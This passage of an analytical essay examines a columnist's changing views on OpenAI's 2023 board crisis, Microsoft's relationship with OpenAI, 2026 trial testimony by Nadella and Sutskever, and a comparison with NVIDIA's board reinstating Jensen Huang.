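The October agreement also supported Siegler's earlier worry about letting OpenAI's board decide when the company had reached AGI. It requires an independent panel of experts to verify any claim by OpenAI that it has reached AGI. Siegler called the old arrangement "a huge conflict of interest" and the new one an improvement, but wondered who would sit on the panel and how they would define AGI when nobody else could. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products also now last until 2032 even if AGI arrives first. That change may matter more than the panel, because it leaves Microsoft with much less to lose if OpenAI declares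 AGI.

In both autumn posts, Siegler blamed the Blip for the bad relations between the companies. In September he wrote that it had "torpedoed the trust between the two sides". In October he said he understood why Microsoft felt burned by "the Sam Altman coup", especially because nobody had warned it.

"Coup" is a loaded word. The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and by then Hagey had explained their reasons at length. Mowshowitz had complained months earlier that Altman's allies used the word to make the firing look like a plot by people worried about AI safety. Siegler doesn't suggest any such plot, but these posts cover only how the firing looked to Microsoft, not why the board did it.

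### "Amateur city"

Siegler's main response to the evidence came on 12 May 2026, the day after Nadella and Sutskever testified and a few hours before Altman did. The column's title, *Take Me Down to the "Amateur City"*, borrows from Nadella's answer to a question about the board's decision to remove Altman: "It was amateur city as far as I'm concerned." Siegler noted in a footnote that many reporters had misquoted this as the more familiar "amateur hour".

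Nadella was talking about the directors, but Siegler thought the description fitted everyone at OpenAI. He concluded from the texts, emails and testimony that "everyone was operating on the fly", including Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Murati as well as the board. The charity structure, he added, probably "didn't help matters". He argued that most start-ups are run by inexperienced people and that investors' billions don't change that quickly, though outsiders who see an enormous valuation assume that professionals are in charge. In his view, Microsoft "may have actually misread the situation" when it expected its investment to make OpenAI more mature.

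This is fairer to the directors than anything he wrote in 2024, because he no longer treats the crisis as their failure alone. It also draws on his experience in venture capital, and much of the testimony supports his view. Sutskever admitted that the board was inexperienced and the process rushed. Murati described a firing with no transition plan. The screenshots in the memo went largely unchecked.

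But "on the fly" describes the weekend after the firing much better than the decision itself. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for a year, and had written 52 pages on why. More importantly, inexperience doesn't explain the directors' central charge, which was that Altman had misled them. Siegler does not say whether he believed them. He comes closest near the end, in a list of human failings, where he writes that "People can be deceptive" without saying whom he means.

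Mowshowitz had warned against this kind of reading a year earlier. He agreed that the directors had botched the firing, but thought that people who treated their incompetence as the real story were missing what Altman had done. Siegler treats everyone involved as an amateur, not only the directors, which similarly makes it seem less important who told the truth.

Siegler's column also quotes a note Nadella sent his executives in 2022, before Microsoft's $10 billion investment: "I don't want to be IBM and OpenAI to be Microsoft." IBM had let Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computers, and Microsoft became the more powerful company. Siegler took the note as a sign of Nadella's maturity, but it also shows that Nadella feared depending on OpenAI at least ten months before the board fired Altman. The Blip may have hurried Microsoft into looking for alternatives, as Siegler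 has argued since 2024, but Nadella already had a reason to look for them.

The testimony also weakens Siegler's 2024 portrayal of Nadella as the one who put Altman back. Nadella's offer of jobs mattered, but the executives' ultimatum put direct pressure on the board, and Sutskever testified that he was not initially aware of Microsoft's plan to absorb the staff. By September 2025 Siegler was saying, more mildly, that OpenAI had reinstated Altman "with the help of Nadella", which fits the evidence better.

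The testimony and documents support his doubts about the charity less clearly. The directors complained about candour and management, and any company's board might fire a chief executive over those. The charity's mission mattered more once the company was in danger. A board with a duty to shareholders could hardly have said that destroying the company might serve the board's purpose, and Sutskever's testimony makes it much harder to dismiss that remark as something the staff invented.

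### The NVIDIA comparison

Siegler returned to the phrase six months later, when another well-known chief executive lost his job and got it back. Jensen Huang, the founding chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, stepped down on 12 November 2026 under pressure over extramarital affairs. *Nvidia's Board Reinstates Jensen Huang As CEO In Surprise Move* (Martin, 2026) reported that the chairman, Harvey Jones, ruled out a return on 18 November. Five days later the board voted unanimously to reinstate Huang, according to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026). The directors said they were satisfied with his candour and, after hearing from senior US officials, were confident that his return posed no risk to national security.

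Siegler wrote about Huang's return as the news broke, in *Jensen Returns • Where is the Siri AI Personal Agent?*. He thought the affair made OpenAI's "amateur city" look "like child's play". The week before, he had said that Huang might come back after a months-long process in which NVIDIA installed new directors, but that there was "no way" it would happen sooner. "I was wrong," he wrote. "And I can't wait to learn why!"

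The settlement at OpenAI included new directors, whereas NVIDIA's board changed its mind and Jones stayed on as chairman. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman over conduct they would not describe in public, while Huang resigned, "officially" (the quotation marks are Siegler's), over private conduct that was already public.

The pressure to bring Altman back came from Microsoft and nearly all of OpenAI's staff. In Huang's case, Siegler suspected it came from President Trump, who praised the decision that day. Siegler remarked sarcastically that this would be "an all-time moment in great corporate governance". He also wondered whether NVIDIA had run out of options after the head of the chip designer Arm turned down the job, and whether it had brought Huang back to steady the share price.

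Siegler had described Altman's return as a rescue, but he mocked NVIDIA's board for taking Huang back so easily, so he doesn't simply side with founders. In both cases he seems to judge directors mainly on whether they seem to know what they are doing. Both cases also fit the idea that a board can formally remove a founder and then find it has no workable replacement, although Siegler offered this only as a guess about NVIDIA.

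The comparison is hard to reconcile with his argument in May that the Blip happened partly because start-ups stumble while mature companies often run like "well-oiled machines". NVIDIA was decades old, immensely profitable and publicly listed, and no charity controlled it. If its board could do something that made the OpenAI board's actions look like child's play, then OpenAI's youth and odd legal structure explain less about November 2023 than Siegler had supposed.
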